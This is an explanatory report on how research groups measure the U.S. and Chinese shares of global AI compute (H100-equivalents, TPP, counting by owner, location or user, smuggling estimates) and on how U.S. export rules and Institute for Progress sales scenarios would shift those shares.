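# U.S. and Chinese shares of global AI compute under different export policies, and what they mean for AI power

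## How compute is measured and which export rules change who gets it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the most powerful of these chips, and the U.S. government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Several research groups have estimated how much of the world's AI compute each country holds, and how the split would change if Washington let more or fewer chips go to China. Their estimates appear to differ widely. Some of the difference reflects real disagreement about Chinese factories or future policy, but much of it comes from the groups' use of different units and counting rules.

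The split matters because, as the think tank CNAS argues in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a large stock of chips lets firms train the most advanced systems, serve them to many users and run the experiments that lead to better methods. In 2024, OpenAI spent most of its compute on research rather than on training or serving its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

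### What the chips do

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. To run it, chips multiply numbers representing the input by these parameters and add up the products. During training, chips run the model on text, measure the error in its prediction of the next word, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this over trillions of words. After training, the parameters stay fixed and the chips only run the model to answer requests, which is called inference.

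Processing speed usually limits training, according to Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a study for the Institute for Progress, a U.S. think tank. The usual limit on inference is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its processor. The H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that the field uses as its standard of comparison, has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia. If it runs a model with 70 billion parameters, each taking up one byte, it has to read all 70 gigabytes for every word fragment it produces for a single user. By a rough calculation, the reading takes about 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators recover much of the idle processing capacity by answering many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters serves them all, but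 memory bandwidth still limits a lot of inference.

Analysts nevertheless add up chips by rated operations per second, the peak arithmetic speed that the manufacturer publishes. This figure is available for most chips, doesn't depend on anyone's software, and can be added across chips. It also suits the way buyers use chips, because a lab that can't get the best chip can connect more of a weaker one. For this reason, Khan and colleagues treat the speed of a single chip as having limited strategic relevance and look at the performance per dollar of whole clusters.

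Counting compute in rated operations leaves out memory bandwidth and software quality, which also affect how useful a chip is. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 with 40% more memory bandwidth, and Nvidia reports up to twice the inference performance, yet in rated operations an H200 counts as exactly one H100. The H20, which Nvidia cut down to fit under U.S. export limits, has far less processing speed but remains highly competitive per dollar for some inference. A total in rated operations therefore understates how well a Chinese fleet full of H20s can serve models. It probably overstates the usefulness of a fleet full of Huawei's Ascend chips, because their software is prone to malfunction and hard to fix, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

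### H100-equivalents

The number of H100-equivalents in a group of chips is the number of H100s that would have the same total rated speed. The research group Epoch AI, in its dataset *AI Chip Owners*, divides each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

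The "8-bit" in that definition means that the chip uses eight binary digits to represent each number. FP8 is an 8-bit format, and FP4 is a 4-bit one. Shorter numbers let a chip do more operations per second, typically with more calculation errors. Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100, H200 and H20) supports formats as short as FP8, while its successor, Blackwell, also computes in FP4. As of December 2025, frontier labs mostly used FP8 even on Blackwells, according to Khan and colleagues. Hoppers could also get part of the benefit of FP4 by storing parameters in four bits and doing the arithmetic in eight, which halves the parameter data the chip has to read and the time it spends waiting for that data.

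"Dense" speeds exclude the gain from sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion FP8 operations per second, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the values are half those listed, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster, so the dense figure is 1,979 trillion. Dividing one chip's dense speed by another's sparse speed therefore gives a ratio that is off by a factor of two.

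In June 2025, for example, Colossus, the chip fleet of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, according to Khan and colleagues. They rate the GB200, a Blackwell, at 5,000 trillion dense FP8 operations per second.

- The 200,000 Hoppers count as 200,000 H100-equivalents, because the H200 and H100 have the same processing speed.
- Each GB200 counts as 5,000 ÷ 1,979, or about 2.53, so 30,000 of them come to roughly 75,800.
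- The fleet totals about 275,800 H100-equivalents, from 230,000 physical chips.

The GB200s make up 13% of the chips but 27% of the compute. News reports usually give chip counts, but readers can infer little about compute from a count without knowing the chip models.

### Total Processing Performance and B300-equivalents

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the U.S. Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, measures chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the full definition, which uses dense speeds and, for a chip with several formats, the format that gives the highest result. A chip reaches the main threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at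 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits, because doubling the operations while halving the bit length leaves TPP unchanged.

An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, about 3.3 times the main threshold. Khan and colleagues describe it as almost ten times over the limit, which is also correct if measured against the lower threshold of 1,600 that the same regulation applies to chips with high performance for their area.

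TPP doesn't measure memory, so a chip like the H20 could have a low TPP and still be useful for inference. The regulations now restrict memory separately. Exporters need a licence to ship high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip, to China if its bandwidth per square millimetre is above a set level. The 2026 rule on H200s limits a chip's total memory bandwidth as well as its TPP.

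The Institute for Progress measures compute in B300-equivalents, named after the flagship Blackwell chip, and compares chips by TPP. It counts 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs as 55,000 B300-equivalents, or five 910Cs per B300. Converting between H100s and B300s is less straightforward because a B300's throughput more than doubles when it switches from FP8 to FP4. Nvidia lists a system of eight B300s at 108 quadrillion dense FP4 operations per second, or 13,500 trillion per chip. In FP8, a B300 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*.

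| Basis of comparison | H100 | B300 | H100s per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense FP8 operations, trillions per second | 1,979 | 4,500 | 2.3 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| Fastest format on each chip, trillions per second | 1,979 (FP8) | 13,500 (FP4) | 6.8 |

In October 2025, the Institute for Progress assumed a slightly faster B300. It estimated that the B30A, a half-size B300 that Nvidia hoped to sell in China, had almost double the TPP of an H100, which makes a full B300 worth a little under four H100s. A million B300-equivalents in its forecasts might therefore mean close to four million H100-equivalents by TPP, or 2.3 million by Epoch AI's method. No single factor converts one group's totals into another's. Any unit that counts FP4 performance also raises the U.S. share, because American firms buy Blackwells and Chinese firms mostly can't. In one of Khan and colleagues' forecasts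 for 2026, the U.S. lead is 21-fold or 49-fold depending only on the number format.

### Which chips, and whose

The installed base is all the AI chips in service at a given date, while new compute is what firms produce or acquire within one year. The Institute for Progress cites a fivefold U.S. advantage in AI supercomputing capacity as of 2025 and a 31-fold advantage in the compute each side would obtain in 2026 if no American chips reached China. These figures are consistent because the first measures the installed base and the second measures new compute. If the United States started a year with 50 units and China with 10, and they added 31 and 1, the U.S. advantage in the installed base would rise from 5 to about 7.4 times (81 ÷ 11). It would take several such years for that ratio to approach the ratio in new compute.

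The count of chips "in service" also includes some that are not yet running. Epoch AI works mainly from chipmakers' revenue, which chipmakers record when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Weeks or months can then pass before a data centre switches the chips on. Because the market is growing so fast, estimated deliveries are noticeably higher than the number of chips in use.

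Analysts can assign a chip to the country of the company that owns it, the country where it is located, or the country of whoever uses it. Epoch AI counts by owner and credits rented chips to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use, so most of it appears in Epoch AI's data under firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This doesn't affect the national totals, because the renters and owners are all American. Counting by owner matters much more when a Chinese company rents chips from a foreign one, because the compute is credited to the owner's country. Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips that companies based in mainland China buy through official channels. It excludes chips they rent abroad, and smuggled chips are in a separate category that users have to switch on.

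An invented world of 100 H100-equivalents shows how far the bases can diverge.

| H100-equivalents | Owner | Location | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | U.S. firm | United States | U.S. firm |
| 5 | U.S. firm | United States | Chinese firm |
| 12 | U.S. firm | Malaysia | Chinese firm |
| 8 | Malaysian firm | Malaysia | Chinese firm |
| 10 | Chinese firm | China | Chinese firm |
| 10 | French firm | France | French firm |

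Adding up each column gives three different worlds out of the same chips.

| Basis | U.S. share | Chinese share | Rest of world | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | 72% | 10% | 18% | 7.2 |
| By location | 60% | 10% | 30% | 6.0 |
| By user | 55% | 35% | 10% | 1.6 |

China's share more than triples from the top row to the bottom row, even though no chips have been shipped. Real remote access is surely smaller relative to China's own stock than in this example, but how much smaller is hard to measure.

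Some estimates measure the two sides of the ratio differently. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a set of projections to 2030, counts U.S. compute by location, as the installed base in the United States, and Chinese compute by user, as the total available to Chinese firms. In the invented world, that gives 60 ÷ 35, or 1.7, and counts five units on both sides. This is a defensible way to ask whether rented chips are eroding an American advantage, but the results don't belong in a series with owner-based ratios.

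### From a ratio to a share

A compute ratio leaves out everyone except the United States and China. To get from a ratio *r* to a share of the world total, one also needs *w*, the fraction that the rest of the world holds:

$$\text{China's share} = \frac{1-w}{1+r} \qquad \text{U.S. share} = \frac{r\,(1-w)}{1+r}$$

With the location figures above, *r* is 6 and *w* is 0.3, so China's share is 10% and the U.S. share is 60%. Leaving out the rest of the world would raise them to 14% and 86%.

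The Institute for Progress forecast that American chipmakers would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese chipmakers 167,000. It assumed that U.S. buyers take 75% of the American chips not sold to China and partner countries take 25%. With no exports or smuggling to China, U.S. buyers would get about 5.17 million, 31 times China's own production. The United States would then have 73% of that year's new compute, its partners 24% and China 2.4%.

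If Chinese production turned out to be twice as large, the ratio would halve to about 15, but the U.S. share would fall only from 73% to a bit under 72%. An error in the small Chinese number therefore changes the ratio much more than the share. A headline that the American lead has halved may reflect a modest number of chips, although a Chinese lab would still benefit from the doubling.

### The export rules, by date

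The scenarios in these estimates mostly come down to which of the following decisions stay in force.

- 7 October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment.
- 17 November 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect, with redrawn chip thresholds, a longer list of countries and coverage of firms with headquarters in China wherever they operate.
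- 5 December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment and extended them to high-bandwidth memory.
- August 2025: The Trump administration began licensing sales of the H20 to China, in what the Institute for Progress describes as limited quantities.
- November 2025: The administration decided against selling China a version of Blackwell, according to Khan and colleagues.
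- 8 December 2025: The news site Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow exports of the H200, as an editor's note to Khan and colleagues' study records.
- 15 January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) wrote the H200 decision into regulation, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
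- 19 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, extended licensing to chips for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered firms.

The export rules have expanded to cover location, ownership and use, the same bases on which the estimates count compute. The 2022 controls applied according to a chip's destination. The 2023 rule added the location of the buyer's headquarters, and guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that this requirement still applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November 2026 rule adds the chips' user, with an aggregate threshold of 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's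 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

The rules are not entirely consistent. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China gets case-by-case review under the January 2026 regulation, but it faces a presumption of denial if it wants the same chips for a site in Malaysia.

Forecasters also can't predict how many chips will move from a rule change alone. The January regulation caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume that has gone to customers in the United States, so the ceiling on H200 exports depends on past American purchases. Exporters must also certify that the sales won't divert manufacturing capacity from American buyers. In effect, they must vouch that supply is elastic, meaning that chipmakers can produce the extra chips rather than take them from other buyers. This is one of the assumptions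 on which the forecasts differ. Chinese regulators can also limit sales, and within weeks of the first H20 licences they barred companies from buying the chip.

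## Who owned the world's AI chips at the end of 2025

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Because chipmakers don't publish lists of their customers, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each designer had sold and then worked out who had bought them. Several analysts use this count of chips by owner as the starting point for forecasting how an export policy would change the split in compute.

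### From revenue to chips

The count covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia and AMD, the basic method is to divide revenue by price. For example, AMD disclosed that it sold $390 million worth of MI308X chips, which it designed to fit under U.S. export limits, to China in 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $12,000 each, that is 32,500 chips.

The revenue figure usually covers several products. AMD reports revenue for its whole data centre division, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) first estimates how much of it came from AI chips. It then splits that amount among models that sold for between $6,000 and $30,000, and divides each part by a range of plausible prices. To account for uncertainty, it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It reports the median result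 and the range that contains the middle 90%. Most of these ranges span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

Google and Amazon mostly keep the chips they design, so their totals can't be estimated from sales to outside customers. You et al. instead estimated Google's TPU total from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, and a model of each chip's production cost. They estimated almost 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

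Epoch AI is least confident in its estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips, for which there is less evidence. Two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic hold about 1.3 million Trainium2s, which You et al. judged to be roughly half of all those in service. That gives 2.5 million chips, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the true number were half a million H100-equivalents lower, China's share of the world total would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

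An error in the Huawei estimate would matter much more. You et al. combined outside analysts' figures into estimates of 180,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 (130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 for 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). The analysts disagree by more than those ranges suggest. The U.S. Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, compared with 800,000 in this count, although the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. If 200,000 were correct for all of Huawei's sales, China's share of world compute would fall below 4%.

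### From chips to owners

Working out who owns Nvidia's chips takes the most work. Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys. Financial analysts attributed about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024 to Microsoft. Data centres brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so Epoch AI estimated Microsoft's share of data centre sales at about 21%. It used the same method for Meta, Amazon and Google, and estimated Oracle's share from sparser evidence.

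Epoch AI then checked the results against the companies' capital spending. Meta's estimated share for 2024 was 11%. If it had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending, which seemed implausible during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised the 2025 estimate to about 13%.

These are shares of revenue, and large buyers get more chips for their money. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a discount *d*, then compared with the average buyer they get

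$$\frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

times as many chips per dollar. With *h* at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, that is 3% to 6% more.

For some owners, power capacity is a better basis for estimating chip counts than revenue. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip, including the rest of the server. Epoch AI used this figure, and higher ones for newer chips, to estimate CoreWeave's chip count from the power capacity it disclosed later.

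| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 15 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.5 million | 17% |

These shares are based on a world total of about 21 million, inferred from Epoch AI's statement that Google's 5 million or so were roughly a quarter of it. The 71% is Epoch AI's own estimate, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

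The last row is the least certain part of the count, because it includes roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns it. Much of it probably belongs to smaller cloud companies, both American and foreign. Nvidia reports that "sovereign AI", its term for projects supported by governments outside the United States, made up 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025.

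The named American companies own 78% of the world's compute. The U.S. share must be higher, because some of the smaller cloud companies are also American. If Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of world compute, the sovereign projects would hold about a tenth of the total, leaving the United States with a little over 80%. American owners would then have about 15 times as much compute as Chinese owners.

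### What the Chinese 5% includes

The Chinese total consists of about 400,000 H100-equivalents that Nvidia sold legally, about 710,000 from Huawei and a small number from AMD. For comparison, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI counts every Huawei chip as Chinese-owned, which is probably close to right. Huawei has reportedly marketed a few thousand chips abroad, but most foreign customers can buy American chips that are faster and cheaper for their performance. The U.S. government has also warned that users of Huawei's chips may face penalties. Epoch AI is less sure of its other assumption, that Huawei sold every chip it made. If some went unsold, the Chinese figure is too high, but the figure also leaves out chips from China's smaller designers, which makes it too low.

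China's share has been falling even though Huawei's output of compute roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's worldwide shipments, measured in H100-equivalents, also nearly tripled, and China lost most of its legal supply from Nvidia because Washington tightened its controls on the H20 in April 2025. Huawei became the largest source of rated compute in China largely because those sales stopped.

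### Smuggled chips and a count from customs records

The 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were on their way to China by the end of 2025, and scales that total up to account for undetected smuggling. A single case, against employees of the server maker Supermicro, accounts for about half of the alleged total. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles.

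The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for 10% to 80%. The analogy is weak evidence, but better evidence may not be available.

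Nvidia's sales already include these chips, presumably under "everyone else", so counting them as China's leaves the world total unchanged. China's share rises to about 8%, or to between 6.5% and 12.5% over the full range, and the compute ratio falls from about 15 to about 10.

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure includes power for the servers around the chips, it comes to about a million H100-equivalents at CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, and more if many of the chips are Blackwells. This is well above Epoch AI's median but within its range. The SemiAnalysis figure dates from December 2026, so it may include smuggling during 2026.

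In October 2026, Epoch AI released a separate count that tracks chips to the country where they end up. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The method relies on customs records and works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). 何 also reports that the United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

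The two counts can largely be reconciled. The U.S. share should be lower by location than by owner because American companies own many chips in data centres abroad. Chinese customs records probably also include some smuggled chips. From January 2024 to December 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Adding smuggled chips to the count by owner raises China's share to about 8%, close to the other count's 10%. Chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei may explain some of the remaining difference.

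Any count for the end of 2025 also goes out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace held through 2026, chips less than a year old would provide about 60% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice what Chinese companies had legally accumulated by the end of 2025.

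### Why the same data also gives China 11%

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners to estimate China's share. It adds up the chips' electrical power instead of their speed. According to a footnote, China's share is 11.5% by power but around 5% in H100-equivalents.

A fleet with 5% of the world's compute and 11.5% of its chip power does less work per watt than everyone else's. The size of the difference follows from the two shares:

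$$\frac{0.05/0.115}{0.95/0.885}\approx 0.4$$

Chinese-owned chips therefore do about 40% as many rated operations per watt as chips owned elsewhere. Europe 2031 attributes this to less efficient Chinese hardware. The H20 probably also contributes, since Nvidia cut its processing speed much more than its power draw.

Europe 2031 acknowledges that measuring compute by power overstates China's share. It uses gigawatts because policymakers have to plan power grids, and because its main comparison is between Europe and the United States, which use the same hardware. The choice is reasonable for those purposes, but a forecast that starts with China at 11% will show it with roughly twice the computing capacity of a forecast that starts at 5%, even if both assume the same chips.

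### The 2025 dataset of large clusters

Before Epoch AI published its count of owners, the usual source for national shares was a list of individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 systems found through company announcements, existing rankings and web searches. It includes only systems that, when they started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. As of March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of the total performance in the dataset and China 15%. The fivefold American advantage that the Institute for Progress cites probably comes from this dataset.

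Pilz and colleagues estimated that their list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but believed that the distribution among countries was still broadly representative. The later count by owner gives some reason to doubt this. In that count, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but the list included few of its TPUs because Google says little about where it installs them. Leaving out so many American chips inflates the Chinese share.

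The Chinese data had gaps too. The Federal Reserve (2026), using a version of the data that runs to July 2025, advised readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The two gaps bias the estimated shares in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the sample alone which is larger.

The difference between the 15% and Epoch AI's 5% is partly real change, since the cluster data stopped in early 2025, before most of that year's Blackwells had shipped. The cluster data also assigned machines by location and compared them at 16 bits. The 15% is best read as a record of what researchers could see in early 2025, and there's little reason to start a new forecast from it.

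### Counting whole data centres

SemiAnalysis, which measures data centre capacity, gives the smallest estimate of the American lead. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 gigawatts in China, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. The rest of Asia has about 15 gigawatts; Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14; and Latin America has about 2. By this measure, the United States has about half of the world's capacity and China a little over a fifth.

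These totals cover data centres of every kind, including those that run websites, ordinary business software and telephone networks. China's state-owned telecom carriers still own a third of the national capacity. Much of the older space was built for small customers, and vacancy is high even as companies run short of space suited to AI. As of September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues had not yet added a separate estimate of AI capacity to their model.

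By a rough calculation, only a small part of the Chinese total is used for AI. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If China's share of that matches its 11.5% share of chip power, it has about 3.5 gigawatts, or one-seventh of the 24 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis counts. The real fraction is probably somewhat higher, since the SemiAnalysis figure is more recent and smuggled chips need power too, but most of the capacity is clearly used for other things. The 2.3-to-1 ratio is therefore very weak evidence of who has more AI chips. It's more useful as a sign that China isn't limited by buildings and electricity.

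Even for data centres as a whole, published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of fifteen, according to Everlyn and colleagues. ByteDance, the largest tenant, occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity, but it is private and files no annual report with U.S. regulators. Several of the biggest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese.

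## What the Institute for Progress expected if Nvidia sold chips to China

In late 2025, after China had lost most of its legal supply from Nvidia, the Institute for Progress published two forecasts of how larger sales to China would change the U.S. and Chinese shares of new compute in 2026. The October paper covered the B30A, the half-size Blackwell chip, and the December paper covered the older H200. The institute opposes large chip sales to China, and its results suit that position. It published enough of its inputs for readers to redo most of the arithmetic and see which assumptions affect the results most.

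### Nine scenarios for the B30A

The Institute for Progress used its forecasts that, in 2026, American companies would produce *T* = 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies would produce *C* = 0.167 million. China buys or smuggles chips equal to a fraction *s* of the planned American output. U.S. buyers get 75% of the rest, and partner buyers get 25%.

If supply is inelastic, each chip that goes to China is one that another customer doesn't get, and the compute ratio is

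$$r = \frac{0.75\,T\,(1-s)}{C + sT}$$

If supply is elastic, the Chinese chips are extra, so U.S. buyers keep their full 0.75*T* and the factor (1 − *s*) disappears.

These two formulas reproduce all nine of the institute's results. The main ones work out as follows:

- With no exports and no smuggling, *s* is zero and the ratio is 5.17 ÷ 0.167, or 31.
- If China smuggles 4% of American output and supply is inelastic, it gains 276,000 and has 443,000 in total. U.S. buyers get 75% of the remaining 6.61 million, or 4.96 million, and the ratio is 11.2.
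- In the conservative sales scenario, China buys 26% of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia accounts for 63% of American output, or 4.34 million, so China buys 1.13 million and has 1.30 million in total. The ratio is 4.0 with elastic supply and 3.3 with inelastic supply.
- In the most aggressive scenario, China buys 45% of the whole American industry's chips and supply is inelastic. China then has 3.27 million and U.S. buyers have 2.84 million. China leads by 1.15 times, which the institute gives as 1.1.

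| What reaches China | Supply | Compute ratio | U.S. share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | either | 31 | 73% | 2% |
| 4% of U.S. output, smuggled | elastic | 11.7 | 70% | 6% |
| 4% of U.S. output, smuggled | inelastic | 11.2 | 70% | 6% |
| 26% of Nvidia's output | elastic | 4.0 | 63% | 16% |
| 26% of Nvidia's output | inelastic | 3.3 | 61% | 18% |
| 45% of Nvidia's output | elastic | 2.4 | 57% | 24% |
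| 45% of Nvidia's output | inelastic | 1.7 | 52% | 30% |
| 45% of U.S. output | elastic | 1.6 | 51% | 32% |
| 45% of U.S. output | inelastic | 0.87 | 40% | 46% |

The shares are percentages of the world's new compute for the year, calculated from the same inputs. Partner countries hold the rest, which falls from 24% in the top row to 13% in the bottom row.

The paper makes a small error in the elastic case with sales by the whole industry. It puts Chinese purchases at 31% of planned output, but the reported ratio of 1.6 requires 45%. Those purchases would be 31% of the enlarged total (45 ÷ 145).

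### How much China would buy

The lower rows of the table depend most on the share that China buys, and the evidence for that share is thin. The Institute for Progress chose 26% because China provided about that share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 export controls. For 45%, it pointed to China's stockpiling of chipmaking equipment in 2024, when several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue there.

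A rough check in dollars favours the lower figure. The B30A's reported price was about $22,500, so 2.26 million of them, equivalent to 1.13 million B300s, would have cost China about $51 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market at $50 billion, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) puts unconstrained Chinese demand for the H200 at $40 billion to $50 billion.

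Buying 45% of Nvidia's output would have cost China about $88 billion. Buying 45% of the whole industry's output would have cost about $140 billion at Nvidia's prices, and Google and Amazon would have had to sell chips they generally only rent out. The institute calls the scenario in which China takes the lead extreme. The scenario is better read as an upper limit on the effect of unrestricted sales than as a forecast.

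### Where the other inputs come from

The 6.89 million figure comes from a calculation that starts with Nvidia's revenue:

1. Analysts expected Nvidia to earn $206.6 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, which nearly matches calendar year 2025. In the first half, 75% of revenue came from data centre chips and systems, so the Institute for Progress estimated $154.7 billion for the full year.
2. Nvidia's sales were reportedly 80% Blackwells, and the institute treated the rest as H100s. At an average of about $45,800 per Blackwell, the revenue corresponds to 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s, or 2.31 million B300-equivalents.
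3. Adding the 1.02 million already installed at the end of 2024 gives an installed base of 3.34 million at the end of 2025.
4. The institute assumed that this installed base would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, to 7.68 million. Nvidia would have to produce 4.34 million B300-equivalents to get there.
5. Nvidia uses 63% of the advanced packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of these chips. Dividing 4.34 million by 0.63 gives 6.89 million for the whole American industry.

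Only the fourth step forecasts 2026, and it extrapolates a growth rate instead of modelling factory capacity. With 2.0-fold growth, American output would be 5.3 million and the ratio without exports would be 24; with 2.5-fold growth, they would be 8.0 million and 36.

The 75/25 split between the United States and its partners seems to come from Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers, which the paper links to. But that 75% is a share of the world total, including China's 15%. Without China, the American share would be 88%, which would raise the ratio from 31 to 36. The dataset also assigns machines to countries by location, while the institute describes its results as compute that American companies acquire. Neither problem changes the overall result much.

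To project smuggling in 2026, the institute started with CNAS's estimate that 140,000 AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. If all of them were H100s, they had as much computing power as 37,000 B300s. American production that year was about 923,000 B300-equivalents, so smugglers took 4%. The institute assumed they would take the same share in 2026, or 276,000 B300-equivalents.

This assumes that smuggling grows as fast as the industry, about 7.5-fold in two years. That is somewhat plausible, because smugglers would be moving newer and faster chips. But if they had moved only as much compute in 2026 as in 2024, the ratio would have been about 25 instead of 11. By the institute's conversion, 276,000 B300-equivalents is about a million H100-equivalents. That is more in one year than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

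### What elastic supply changes

The two versions of each scenario differ only by the factor (1 − *s*). With 4% smuggling, this factor hardly affects the ratio. But when China buys 45% of all American chips, inelastic supply cuts the U.S. total almost in half, which puts China ahead.

The institute gave two reasons why supply might be inelastic. Chipmakers might be unable to expand production, or Chinese companies might buy their own chips and stop renting from American cloud companies, which would then need fewer chips. The second reason makes sense if compute is counted by owner, but the switch changes much less if compute is counted by user, because the Chinese companies were already using the compute they rented.

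In October 2025 the institute left open which version was more realistic. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) concluded that chip supply for 2026 was almost completely inelastic. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its 3-nanometre production was three times its capacity. All three major makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold their output through 2026, and one of them, Micron, could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand. Suppliers have reasons to overstate demand, but Nvidia's behaviour supports the same conclusion. In early March 2026, while waiting for Chinese import approvals, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its newest chips for American customers.

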